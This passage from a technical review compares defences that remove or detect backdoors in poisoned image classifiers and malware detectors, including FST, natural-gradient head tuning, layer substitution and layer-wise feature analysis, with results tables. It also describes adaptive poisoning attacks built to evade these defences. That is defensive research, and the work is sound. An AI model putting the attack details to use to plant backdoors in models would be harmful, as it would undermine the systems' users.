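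$$\min_{\phi,\,W}\; \mathcal{L}_{CE}(\phi, W) + \gamma\,\langle W, W^{ori}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W\| = \|W^{ori}\|$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on clean images. The second is the inner product of the two heads, which is the sum of each new weight times the old weight in the same position. The strength $\gamma$ is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on GTSRB.

The inner product equals $\|W\|\,\|W^{ori}\|\cos\omega$, where $\omega$ is the angle between the two heads when we treat each as one long vector. Without the constraint, training could lower the penalty without limit by making $W$ longer, and the penalty would outweigh the loss on clean images. With the length fixed, the penalty depends only on the angle. It is highest when the new head equals the old one, near zero for a typical random head, and lowest when the new head is the old one with every weight's sign reversed.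 Min and colleagues take an ordinary gradient step and then rescale the head to its original length. They do this for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for FE-tuning and FT-init.

The backbone's weights don't appear in the penalty, so the penalty has no direct effect on them. It works through the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to an image's features is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{CE} = W^T(p - y)$$

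Here $p$ is the vector of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The head's weights therefore determine the directions in which training pushes the features. Features that suited the old head give large errors under a head that points elsewhere. The easiest way to reduce those errors would be for the head to drift back towards its old weights, as it presumably does in FT-init, but the penalty counteracts that drift. Most of the adjustment then happens in the backbone.

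Min and colleagues would have preferred to directly push the features of triggered images away from those of clean images. A defender can't do that without knowing the trigger, so their method uses the old head as a stand-in for the features that the attack relied on. The loss doesn't guarantee that triggered images end up with the features of their true class, so this has to be established by experiment.

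FST can also act on the head alone, as the original toy network shows. Its old head had weights of 4, 4 and 10, with the 10 on the yellow-square feature. The gradient of the penalty is $\gamma W^{ori}$, so at every step the penalty pushes these weights down in the proportion 4:4:10. Training on clean images counteracts this for the first two weights, which the network uses to recognise signs. No clean image activates the yellow-square feature, so nothing counteracts the penalty on the third weight, and it becomes negative. A yellow square then makes the answer "speed limit" less likely, even if the backbone has not changed. Neither ordinary gradient descent nor the natural gradient could move that weight.

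FST's success is therefore weaker evidence for moving the features than it first appears. Min and colleagues found that the features had moved, and their maps of the feature space show triggered images leaving the target class. But they did not test the penalty with the backbone frozen, so their results don't show how much of the repair could be achieved by changing the head alone.

### The results, with Natural Gradient Fine-tuning rerun

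The main experiments cover 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, 16 on GTSRB, and nine on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. All poisoning rates are 5% or lower. Min and colleagues also ran Natural Gradient Fine-tuning, using its published code. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, for ResNet-18 unless the column names another network.

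| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 87.81 | 88.20 | 89.29 | 82.13 | 95.41 |
| Natural gradient, head only | 15.00 | 5.15 | 8.94 | 21.47 | 45.39 |
| FT-init | 43.90 | 34.86 | 35.26 | 67.04 | 1.90 |
| FE-tuning | 11.75 | 14.30 | 5.26 | 43.87 | 0.01 |
| FST | 0.52 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

FST did best in every column but the last, where FE-tuning beat it by 0.18 points. Its worst result on ResNet-18 was 3.24%, for the Blended attack on GTSRB. It also worked at poisoning rates of 10% to 30%, and with only 50 clean images it kept overall attack success on CIFAR-10 below 2%. The penalty seems essential, because when Min and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1, attack success fell rapidly to below 5%, and larger values made little further difference.

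Not all the published averages are reliable. For Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, another defence in the comparison, the listed CIFAR-10 average is 54.46%, but the 19 individual rates average 21.35%. FST still performs far better.

At low poisoning rates, repair with the natural gradient removed some backdoors less completely, as Min and colleagues would expect. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success after the repair was 2.58% at 5% poisoning and 10.16% at 0.5%. The label-consistent attack succeeded more than half the time after the repair at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

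The same figures cast doubt on the claim that the features *have* to change. Over the eight combinations in the earlier table, training only the head with the natural gradient left an average attack success rate of 19.5%, while ordinary training of the same head left 90.91%. Full fine-tuning and FT-init, which both train the backbone, did much worse than the natural gradient, and FE-tuning did only slightly better, at 15.11%. On GTSRB and on ResNet-50, the natural gradient beat both FT-init and FE-tuning.

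The Blended attack at 1% is an especially awkward case because Min and colleagues use it to illustrate the tangling of triggered and clean features. With that backbone frozen, training with the natural gradient produced a head that classified only 10.73% of triggered images as the target class and still had a clean accuracy of 91.50%. Such a head could not exist if most triggered images had the same features as clean images of the target class. The features may still have been close together, and ordinary training did fail to find such a head.

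On Tiny-ImageNet, the poisoning rate had the opposite effect. After repair with the natural gradient, BadNets still succeeded 55.39% of the time with 5% poisoning, 34.57% with 1% and 27.02% with 0.5%, although it had succeeded almost every time before repair at all three rates. These experiments used Swin, a transformer network pre-trained on ImageNet, and the natural gradient ran for only 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002, compared with 100 epochs at 0.015 on CIFAR-10. Some of the 45.39% average may therefore reflect too little training rather than a limit on what the head can do.

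At low poisoning rates, a defender who trains in the ordinary way also needs some way to move the weights away from their backdoored values. The experiments don't show that this requires changing the features, but doing so with FST was the most reliable method in these tests. It beat the best head-only method by a wide margin on most datasets and by a small margin on ResNet-50.

#### Attacks designed to hide among clean features

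If tangled features defeat defenders, an attacker could tangle them on purpose. Adaptive-Blend does this by poisoning only 0.3% of the data and adding extra images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network learns a less clear-cut response to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, FST reduced the attack's success rate from 83.03% to 1.37%, while the natural gradient left it at 28.52%. FST worked less well against a related attack with a patch when the attacker added more correctly labelled images. With 450 of them, the attack still succeeded 5.42% of the time after repair, though it was also much weaker before repair, at 54.23%.

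Min and colleagues also built attacks in which the attacker controls training and penalises the network for any difference between triggered and clean features. After FST, every version of these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### When the classifier has several linear layers

VGG19-BN, an older network design, ends in more than one linear layer. When Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last of them, FST worked poorly against BadNets and Blended. They then added up the inner products for all the linear layers:

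$$\gamma\sum_i \langle W_i, W_i^{ori}\rangle$$

Attack success fell considerably, with no loss of clean accuracy. Averaged over all the attacks, it was 6.18% with the extended version, compared with 21.85% for the natural gradient, 40.69% for FT-init and 52.58% for FE-tuning. The extended version was less consistent here than on the other networks, and Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 45.44% of the time.

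Min and colleagues suggest that the extra layers are the reason, but don't explain how. One plausible mechanism is that when the penalty forces the last layer to turn in a new direction, the layer just below it can turn to match, so the convolutional layers can keep producing the features that the attack relied on. If so, the penalty has to cover every layer that could easily compensate. "The last layer" is also an uncertain target for a repair, because a network's designer may have split the same decision across two or three layers.

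### Reconstructing what the trigger does to the features

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, also train the whole network, but they first estimate how the trigger shifts the features. A trigger-activated change is the difference that a trigger makes to a neuron's activation, and in the features these differences form the vector $\delta$ from the first section. A defender without the trigger can't measure $\delta$, so Iwahana and colleagues compute a substitute for it.

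For each class $k$, they look for the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would move *every* clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(h_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all images } i \text{ and all classes } j \neq k$$

The constraint is the first section's condition for a successful attack, without the constants $b$. With 2,500 clean images and ten classes, there are 22,500 constraints for each $k$, but only the hardest image for each rival class matters, which leaves nine. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

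That solution is always a weighted sum of the differences $w_k - w_j$. The method therefore estimates the trigger's effect from the head and uses clean images only to set the coefficients in the sum. In a backdoored network, the estimate correlates strongly with the true $\delta$, which suggests that the head contains a good deal of information about the attack.

The next step is to identify the target class. Training on poisoned data pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean images, so the target class should need an unusually small shift. Iwahana and colleagues standardise the lengths of the ten shifts and look for an outlier. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target class was 2.35 standard deviations below the mean, and the next-lowest class was 0.44 below. They identified the target class correctly for all six attacks on all three datasets.

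Finally, they fine-tune with the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(Wh_i + b,\; y_i) + \beta\,\ell\big(W(h_i + s_t) + b,\; y_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $t$ is the target class they identified and $y_i$ is the correct label. The second term trains the network to give the right answer even after the reconstructed shift. Karim and colleagues had much the same aim for the head alone, but Iwahana and colleagues update all the layers. They did not try updating only the head, although the same loss would allow it, so their results don't tell us whether the backbone had to change.

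With 10% poisoning and 5% of the training set available as clean data, the method reduced the average attack success rate to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on GTSRB and 0.41% on Tiny-ImageNet. Its worst result was 10.88%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Identifying the target class correctly was not vital for removing backdoors. Using the shift of a randomly chosen class at each step raised the CIFAR-10 average to only 4.73%, though clean accuracy fell somewhat. Pruning the neurons identified from the shift, instead of fine-tuning, left an attack success rate of 46.02%.

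#### How the older methods rank

Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with eight others. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, for their method and four of the others. FT-SAM fine-tunes the whole network with sharpness-aware minimisation, shared adversarial unlearning trains the network on deliberately misleading inputs, and fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network.

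| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed shift | 2.43 | 2.39 | 1.73 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 1.14 | 0.09 | 2.59 |
| FT-SAM | 2.02 | 34.09 | 6.46 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.57 | 65.36 | 13.63 |
| FST | 39.93 | 35.53 | 21.46 |

They also use a combined score that rises as attack success falls and drops with any loss of clean accuracy. A repair that changes nothing scores 50%, and a perfect one scores close to 100%. FT-SAM scored highest on CIFAR-10, with 98.41% to their own method's 97.90%. Shared adversarial unlearning scored highest on GTSRB, and their own method scored highest on Tiny-ImageNet and on ResNet-50.

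The choice of layers can't explain this ranking, because every method in the table fine-tunes both the backbone and the head. Their results range from removing the backdoor almost completely to barely removing it.

Iwahana and colleagues' result for FST is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Min and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.01% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. Iwahana and colleagues found 100% with the same type of network, the same poisoning rate, the published code and the same penalty strength. The most obvious difference is the trigger. Min and colleagues stamped a checkerboard pattern on the images, while Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower. The sunflower version resisted other methods too. Fine-pruning left it at 100% on CIFAR-10, and six of the eight older methods left it above 90% on GTSRB. But FST also left the Trojan attack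 at 80.29% and Blended at 36.19% on CIFAR-10, so a defender can't count on 0.52% in practice.

### Other comparisons

In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) got results much closer to those of Min and colleagues. They ran FST against six older attacks on four datasets at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, with a clean set 2% as large as the training set. After repair, the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time in only one of the 72 combinations. That was WaveAttack, which hides its trigger in an image's fine detail and still succeeded 13.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. Eight of the combinations are weak evidence, because BppAttack succeeded less than half the time at the two lower poisoning rates even before repair. Their own newer attack, which steers triggered images into regions of the feature space with few clean images, survived FST far more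 often.

Ordinary full fine-tuning also performs poorly in other experiments, though not in all of them. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it barely reduced the attack success rates of Blended (92.94% to 92.40%) and SIG (89.04% to 83.87%), but lowered that of BadNets to 8.43%. In the same comparison, FT-SAM left Blended at 49.67% and Trojan at 88.12%, whereas Iwahana and colleagues got both below 5% with it.

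*TARE* (2026) shows how much the results of full fine-tuning can depend on the set-up. Full fine-tuning cleared all 11 backdoors in a standard benchmark with 10% poisoning, but only one of eight in a separate set-up with 5% poisoning. After fine-tuning, the BadNets attack still succeeded 1.5% of the time in the benchmark and 37% of the time in the other set-up. Min and colleagues would predict worse results at the lower poisoning rate, but the two set-ups also used different networks and code.

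The Blended attack seems particularly hard to remove at a low poisoning rate. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) found it the most difficult attack to remove, and the existing defences it tested struggled to get the attack success rate below 25%. The paper's own method left a success rate of 12.46% on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning. Min and colleagues reported 0.19% for FST at the same poisoning rate.

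Disagreements on this scale are common in the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. Over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and good results on such small datasets often did not carry over to harder ones. FST's results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB therefore need more support from larger datasets.

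*PBP* (2024) compared methods from both sides of the argument on networks that detect malware rather than classify images. It tested ordinary head-only tuning, full fine-tuning, FT-init, FE-tuning and FST. The attacker wants malware with the trigger to pass as harmless. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Android apps.

| Poisoning rate | No repair | Head-only tuning | Full fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
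|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.91 | 98.69 | 81.53 | 82.36 | 70.38 | 81.12 |
| 1% | 99.90 | 99.90 | 100 | 98.62 | 97.07 | 98.76 |
| 2% | 99.45 | 98.86 | 100 | 56.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 99.72 | 100 | 100 | 99.90 | 56.09 | 1.90 |

Head-only tuning never worked here, and FST worked only at the two higher poisoning rates, where a defender needs it least. Nobody tried the natural gradient, the best head-only method, on these models, so the table does not compare it with FST.

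For Windows programs, all five methods left attack success above 99% at every poisoning rate. The attacker had built the trigger from values typical of harmless software, so a network that learned to ignore the trigger might also have lost evidence it needed for ordinary programs. *PBP*'s method reduced attack success to between 15% and 18%. It adds noise to all the weights, picks out neurons throughout the network that seem to matter most to the backdoor, and reverses the training updates for those neurons on every second pass through the clean data.

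## The case that a few layers matter, and not always the last

Some researchers argue that a backdoor depends on a small set of layers, which changes with the network and the trigger. If they are right, always repairing the last layer or always retraining the whole network won't suit every model, and a defender should first find the layers that matter and could leave the rest alone.

Two groups identify layers they call "critical" to a backdoor, but their tests differ and can pick different layers in the same network. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, swap layers between a backdoored network and a clean one and check whether the attack still works. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, leave the network unchanged and compare its features for triggered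 and clean images at every layer.

### Swapping layers with a clean copy

Zhuang and colleagues call their test layer substitution analysis. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on clean data until it converges. Then train a copy of it on poisoned data until the copy has learned the backdoor.
2. Replace one layer of the backdoored network with the same layer from the clean network and measure the attack success rate. Put the original layer back and repeat for every other layer. Rank the layers by how far each swap lowered the rate.
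3. Go in the other direction. Copy the top-ranked layer from the backdoored network into the clean one, then add the next, and so on, until the backdoor reappears. The layers copied so far are the critical ones.

Step 2 ranks the layers by $A - A_l$, where $A$ is the attack success rate of the backdoored network and $A_l$ is its rate when layer $l$ is replaced with the clean version. Step 3 stops when the clean network, with layers copied from the backdoored one, reaches a rate of at least $\tau A$. Zhuang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95.

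The toy network with the yellow-square feature shows why step 3 is necessary. Swapping in either clean layer disabled its attack, so step 2 gives both layers the largest possible drop. But copying only the backdoored head into the clean network doesn't restore the backdoor, because the clean early layer never activates the yellow-square feature. The backdoor reappears only when both backdoored layers are copied in, so the test identifies both.

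Swapping one layer at a time can also underrate layers that matter. Suppose a network detected the trigger in two separate layers, and either was enough for the attack. Replacing one of them would leave the attack working, so both would rank low. Step 3 might then copy several irrelevant layers before reaching one that mattered.

#### The network in which one layer decided the outcome

The clearest result comes from a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Replacing a single layer of the backdoored network with its clean version stopped the attack only when that layer was the one named fc1. Copying the backdoored fc1 into the clean network was enough to create the backdoor, but copying all the layers except fc1 was not. Moving the trigger to other parts of the image did not change the result.

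The layer that mattered, fc1 ("fc" stands for "fully connected"), is the one just before the head. Zhuang and colleagues call this a five-layer network, though they list only four layers with weights: two convolutional layers, fc1 with 128 units, and the head, which is also fully connected and has ten outputs, one for each class. Swapping the head between the clean and backdoored networks neither disabled this backdoor nor created it.

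The result is less striking if we count weights instead of layers. Because fc1 connects every output of the convolutional layers to each of its 128 units, it has more than a million weights, about 98% of the network's total, while the head has 1,280. Swapping fc1 is close to swapping the whole network, so we would expect it to have a substantial effect. A fairer comparison would change each layer by the same amount. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that in a language model, different layers seemed to carry the backdoor once the edits were equal in size.

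#### ResNet-18 and VGG-19

ResNet-18 makes a better test case, because its weights are spread over many layers and its head is small. Zhuang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and found that the critical layers depended on the trigger:

- With a square, an apple or a watermark as the trigger, about 9% of the layers were critical. The exact set varied with the shape, but it always included the head.
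- With dynamic triggers, which a generator network produces, 17 layers were critical, or 41%.
- With an Instagram filter applied to the whole image, only three convolutional layers were critical, or 7%. The head was not among them.

In these figures, Zhuang and colleagues count each set of weights and each set of added constants (biases) as a separate layer, so ResNet-18 has 62 layers instead of 18. The percentages appear to leave out the biases, which were never critical.

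The filter result is the best evidence in this work against always repairing the head. In step 3, the backdoor reappeared in a network with a clean head and only three backdoored convolutional layers. That head had never been trained on a triggered image, yet it classified triggered images as the target class. Min and colleagues would expect this if the backbone gives triggered images the features of that class. Simple-Tuning had a milder form of the same problem on ResNet-18.

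Even so, the test used only one clean head, and Zhuang and colleagues did not test any repairs. Their result shows that an ordinary clean head can fail, but not that every head would. Natural Gradient Fine-tuning might find one that responds less to the filter.

For the patch-like triggers, the critical layers included the head, which fits Karim and colleagues' success in removing BadNets by training the head alone. But other layers were critical too. Across 12 combinations of learning rate and training length, Zhuang and colleagues found between four and ten critical layers. At a learning rate of 0.01, the number rose from seven after 20 epochs to ten after 50, whereas at 0.1 it stayed at four or five. Which layers are critical therefore depends partly on how the attacker trained the network, though changing the initial random weights made little difference.

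Zhuang and colleagues report that a small share of VGG-19's layers was critical, but they do not say which ones. This supports the claim that few layers matter, but does not indicate whether the head is one of them.

Zhuang and colleagues also mention a result that seems to conflict with theirs. They say that Maini and colleagues (2023) used a similar test and found that no particular layers were responsible for memorising noisy training examples. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that memorising a set of hard examples requires more changes to the weights than linking one trigger to one label.

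#### The test repeated in 2026

Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the same three types of network in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*. They trained the clean and backdoored copies separately from a shared starting model, instead of training one from the other, and stopped copying layers once the attack success rate reached 80% of the original. They report that the critical layers generally stayed the same as federated training went on. Zhuang and colleagues had also found that the sets of critical layers were similar, but not identical, from one round to the next.

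Foroughi and colleagues' work supports the idea that a model's critical layers are fairly stable, but they do not list the layers they found, so we can't tell whether fc1 or ResNet-18's head was among them.

They also point out a weakness of swapping. Each layer learns to work with the outputs of the layers before it, so a transplanted layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and both clean accuracy and attack success often fall. A large drop in attack success in step 2 could therefore mean that the layer carried the backdoor or that the swap damaged the network. Measuring clean accuracy after each swap would help to distinguish the two. Step 3 also helps, since damage alone would be unlikely to make a clean network classify triggered images as the attacker's chosen class.

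### Finding the layer where triggered images stand out

Jebreel and colleagues work from the position of a user who has a suspect model and a few clean images, but no clean model. For each layer $l$, they average the features of clean images from the target class to get a centroid $c^l$. They then compare the features $a^l$ of any other image with that centroid, using cosine similarity:

$$s^l = \frac{a^l \cdot c^l}{\|a^l\|\,\|c^l\|}$$

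The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To see where a backdoor becomes visible, Jebreel and colleagues plotted the average similarity at each layer for clean images of the target class and for triggered images that the model put in that class.

They did this for six attacks, two networks (ResNet-18 and the smaller MobileNetV2) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and GTSRB). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, label-consistent, WaNet, SSBA and IAD, which generates a different visible trigger for each image. In the second half of the network, clean images began to resemble the target class first, and triggered images did so only in later layers. The gap between the two was widest at a layer in the second half, which is the critical layer as Jebreel and colleagues define it.

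In the original toy network, a stop sign with a yellow square has the features (1, 0, 1) and an ordinary speed-limit sign has (0, 1, 0), so their similarity is 0. The head turns these into the scores (4, 10) and (0, 4), whose similarity is 0.93. A defender could easily tell the two images apart just before the head, but not after it. In the other version, where the two signs already look alike before the head, the defender would have to compare them at an earlier layer.

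Both cases occur in real networks. In a MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB and backdoored with BadNets, triggered and clean images had similar features in the last layer before the head. The next table shows the percentage of triggered images that Jebreel and colleagues detected on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using one layer at a time. They count each block of convolutions as one layer, so layer 9 produces the features and layer 10 is the head.

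| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.00 | 68.82 | 98.08 | 59.82 | 0.00 |
| IAD | 78.65 | 88.81 | 99.65 | 99.10 | 2.36 |

The near-total failure at layer 10 is expected, since a successful attack makes the head's output for a triggered image resemble its output for the target class. The WaNet result is more informative, because a defender who looked only at the features entering the head would miss about 40% of the triggered images, although almost all of them were detectable one block earlier.

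A defender without the trigger can't plot the gap, so Jebreel and colleagues estimate its position from clean images. They find the layer in the second half of the network where clean target images move the most towards the centroid. In their experiments, the widest gap nearly always fell at that layer or one of the two before it. The exception was WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2, where those layers still showed a clear gap. The detector adds up an image's similarity over the three layers and flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images.

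#### How much the choice of layer matters for detection

Activation clustering, an older detector, usually uses only the features just before the head. It splits the samples assigned to a class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned. Jebreel and colleagues compared it with their own method, averaging the results over the six attacks. In the table, "found" is the percentage of triggered images a detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the percentage of clean images it flagged.

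| Detector | CIFAR-10, found | CIFAR-10, false alarms | GTSRB, found | GTSRB, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.94 | 31.83 | 24.74 | 12.34 |
| Layer-wise analysis | 98.09 | 1.34 | 100.00 | 5.92 |

Activation clustering was hardly usable even on CIFAR-10, where it flagged nearly a third of the clean images. On GTSRB it detected 99.06% of SSBA's triggered images and 43.85% of IAD's, but less than 5% for each of the other four attacks. The decline may not be due to the dataset alone, because the CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-18 and the GTSRB tests used MobileNetV2.

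To separate the effect of the layer from that of the method, Jebreel and colleagues ran both detectors on both sets of features, for BadNets on GTSRB. Nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of layers. Using the features just before the head, activation clustering found 0.3% of the triggered images and the new method found 1.31%. Using the layers chosen by the new method, activation clustering found 96.32% and the new method found 99.99%.

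The position of the gap is also relevant to Min and colleagues' argument about low poisoning rates. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the layer-wise detector found 99.64% of triggered images when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data, and 99.83% at 10%. So even at a rate where ordinary fine-tuning fails, the trigger can have a clear effect at or before the critical layer.

An attacker who controls training can try to make triggered images harder to distinguish from the target class by penalising their distance from the class's centroid at every layer. With a strong penalty, layer-wise analysis still detected 94.20% of triggered images, compared with 26.22% for activation clustering. A slightly stronger penalty cut layer-wise analysis's detection rate to 24.20%, but it also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 90.33% to 79.97%, a drop that a user would probably notice.

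None of this work repairs the model. Jebreel and colleagues block suspicious inputs but leave the backdoor in place, and they did not test whether retraining the critical layer would remove it. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that such measurements could guide pruning or fine-tuning, but they warn that the results depend on which layers and metrics a defender chooses.

It's also unclear whether the layer where a backdoor is most visible is the one to change. For patch triggers on ResNet-18, Zhuang and colleagues' swaps always identified the head, while in Jebreel and colleagues' analysis the gap between triggered and clean images closes by the head's output. These findings are compatible because a layer can turn a visible difference into the wrong label, in which case the difference is easiest to see before that layer acts.

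#### No single depth works for every attack

Jebreel and colleagues' rule of looking in the second half of the network may not hold for attacks without a single target class. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied "all-to-all" attacks, in which a trigger makes the network classify images from each class as the next one. They drew t-SNE maps of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at different depths of a ResNet-18, with 10% of the data poisoned. With a BadNets trigger, poisoned and clean images were separate in early and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. With WaNet, they were hard to separate in most layers.

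Hou and colleagues therefore combine information from all the hidden layers. For each training image, they take the most unusual activation from every feature map (the grid of activations that a convolutional filter produces) and look for a tight cluster of images. They drop the last few layers and try again if the clean classes form separate clusters. Their method finds poisoned training data, so it requires the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks.

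Other measurements also show that depth matters, but the results vary by attack. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compared triggered images from other classes with clean images of the target class. For most attacks, the similarity was lower in the 13th and 17th layers than in earlier ones, but IAD and BppAttack were exceptions. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) found that the features of triggered and clean images were separable under some attacks but not others, and attributed this mainly to the trigger and to how well the network represents features.

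### A defence that replaces only critical layers

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, built a defence for federated learning on the idea that only a few layers need replacing. The server doesn't swap layers to find the critical ones. Instead, it measures how much the clients disagree about the direction in which each layer should change. If $\Delta_i^l$ is client $i$'s update to layer $l$, the disagreement is the average over all pairs of clients of

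$$1 - \frac{\Delta_i^l \cdot \Delta_j^l}{\|\Delta_i^l\|\,\|\Delta_j^l\|}$$

The reasoning is that malicious clients, unlike honest ones, push some layers towards linking the trigger with the target class. In every round, the server selects the five layers where clients' updates disagree most. It groups clients by their updates to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest group. A further check, which also uses evidence from earlier rounds, corrects mistakes by moving clients between the trusted and suspect groups.

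At this point, most defences would discard the updates from clients judged malicious. Abacha and colleagues keep them but replace the five critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client. The server then gives each altered update 30% of the normal weight.

The defence was tested with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and the results were averaged over three attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 81.91% to 1.77% and clean accuracy from 90.05% to 87.65%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, attack success fell from 76.62% to 0.24% and clean accuracy from 69.75% to 66.68%. The defence depends on a clear majority of clients being honest. On CIFAR-10, against a single type of attack, it kept attack success below 1.6% when up to 35% of the clients were malicious, but attack success rose to 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%.

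These results fit the view that a few layers carry most of the backdoor, since the attack failed even though the server kept all the other layers of the malicious updates. But they are not a strong test of that view. The reduced weight would have weakened any backdoor in those other layers, and Abacha and colleagues do not compare their five layers with five chosen at random. Clients with different kinds of data may also send different updates for a layer even when none of them is malicious. Finally, the method keeps a backdoor out during training, which is in some ways easier than removing one from a finished model.

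### What a clean reference copy requires

Layer substitution would be a useful guide to repair, but defenders would struggle to use it because it requires a clean network with the same architecture as the suspect one and much of the same training history. Networks that start from different random weights can learn similar features but store them in a different order, so a layer moved from one to the other would receive its inputs in the wrong order. Defenders would also need the trigger to measure attack success.

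Zhuang and colleagues had all of these because they planted the backdoors themselves, but someone who downloads a suspect model normally has none of them. A defender who had a clean network of equal quality could use that instead.

Federated learning, unusually, provides something close to a clean copy of the model. All clients start each round from the same shared model, so an honest client's layers fit into a malicious client's update. Abacha and colleagues can therefore borrow layers from honest clients without needing a clean dataset on the server, which they note is often unavailable.

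Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean images may not give other defenders a clean copy. Min and colleagues found that at low poisoning rates, ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor working, so the fine-tuned layers could still carry it. If the attacker started from a public pre-trained model, defenders could use that model as the reference for the backbone, but it would usually have been trained on different classes and so would have no matching head to swap in.

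Jebreel and colleagues' analysis avoids these problems because it requires only clean images. They used 1,000 for CIFAR-10 (about 100 per class) and 1,263 for GTSRB (about 29 per class). With these images, a defender can estimate where a trigger would be most visible, but has to find out by trial which layers to repair.

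## How strongly poisoned samples affect the last layer

Zhuang and colleagues swapped layers to test which ones a backdoor depends on after training. Another approach is to trace how strongly the poisoned training samples affected each layer. If the backdoor were mainly in the head, we would expect those samples to have affected the head more than the rest of the network.

Researchers have found clear signs of poisoning in the last layer and can identify many backdoored models from that layer alone. It is much less clear whether poisoning affects the last layer more than it affects other layers.

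### How to estimate a sample's influence

The influence of a training sample on a prediction is the amount by which the loss on that prediction would change if we trained without the sample. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the network once for every sample. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula as

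$$I(i, \text{test}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{test}^T\, H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training sample $i$ with respect to the weights, $g_{test}$ is the same gradient for the test input, $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, and $n$ is the number of training samples. Multiplying $g_i$ by $H^{-1}$ estimates how the sample changed the weights, and multiplying by $g_{test}$ converts that change into an effect on the test loss. A positive result means the sample supported the prediction. When a model assigns a triggered image to the target class, the poisoned samples should have a large positive influence on that prediction.

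The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found influence estimates fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50.

### The gradient in the head

In the head, the gradient has a simple form. The softmax function turns the head's scores $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score $z_i$ is $p_i - y_i$. The chain rule then gives

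$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = p_i - y_i$$

For each image, the gradient for a class's row of weights in the last layer is the prediction error for that class times the image's feature vector. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each image adds a multiple of its feature vector to the row of its labelled class and subtracts smaller or equal multiples from the other rows.

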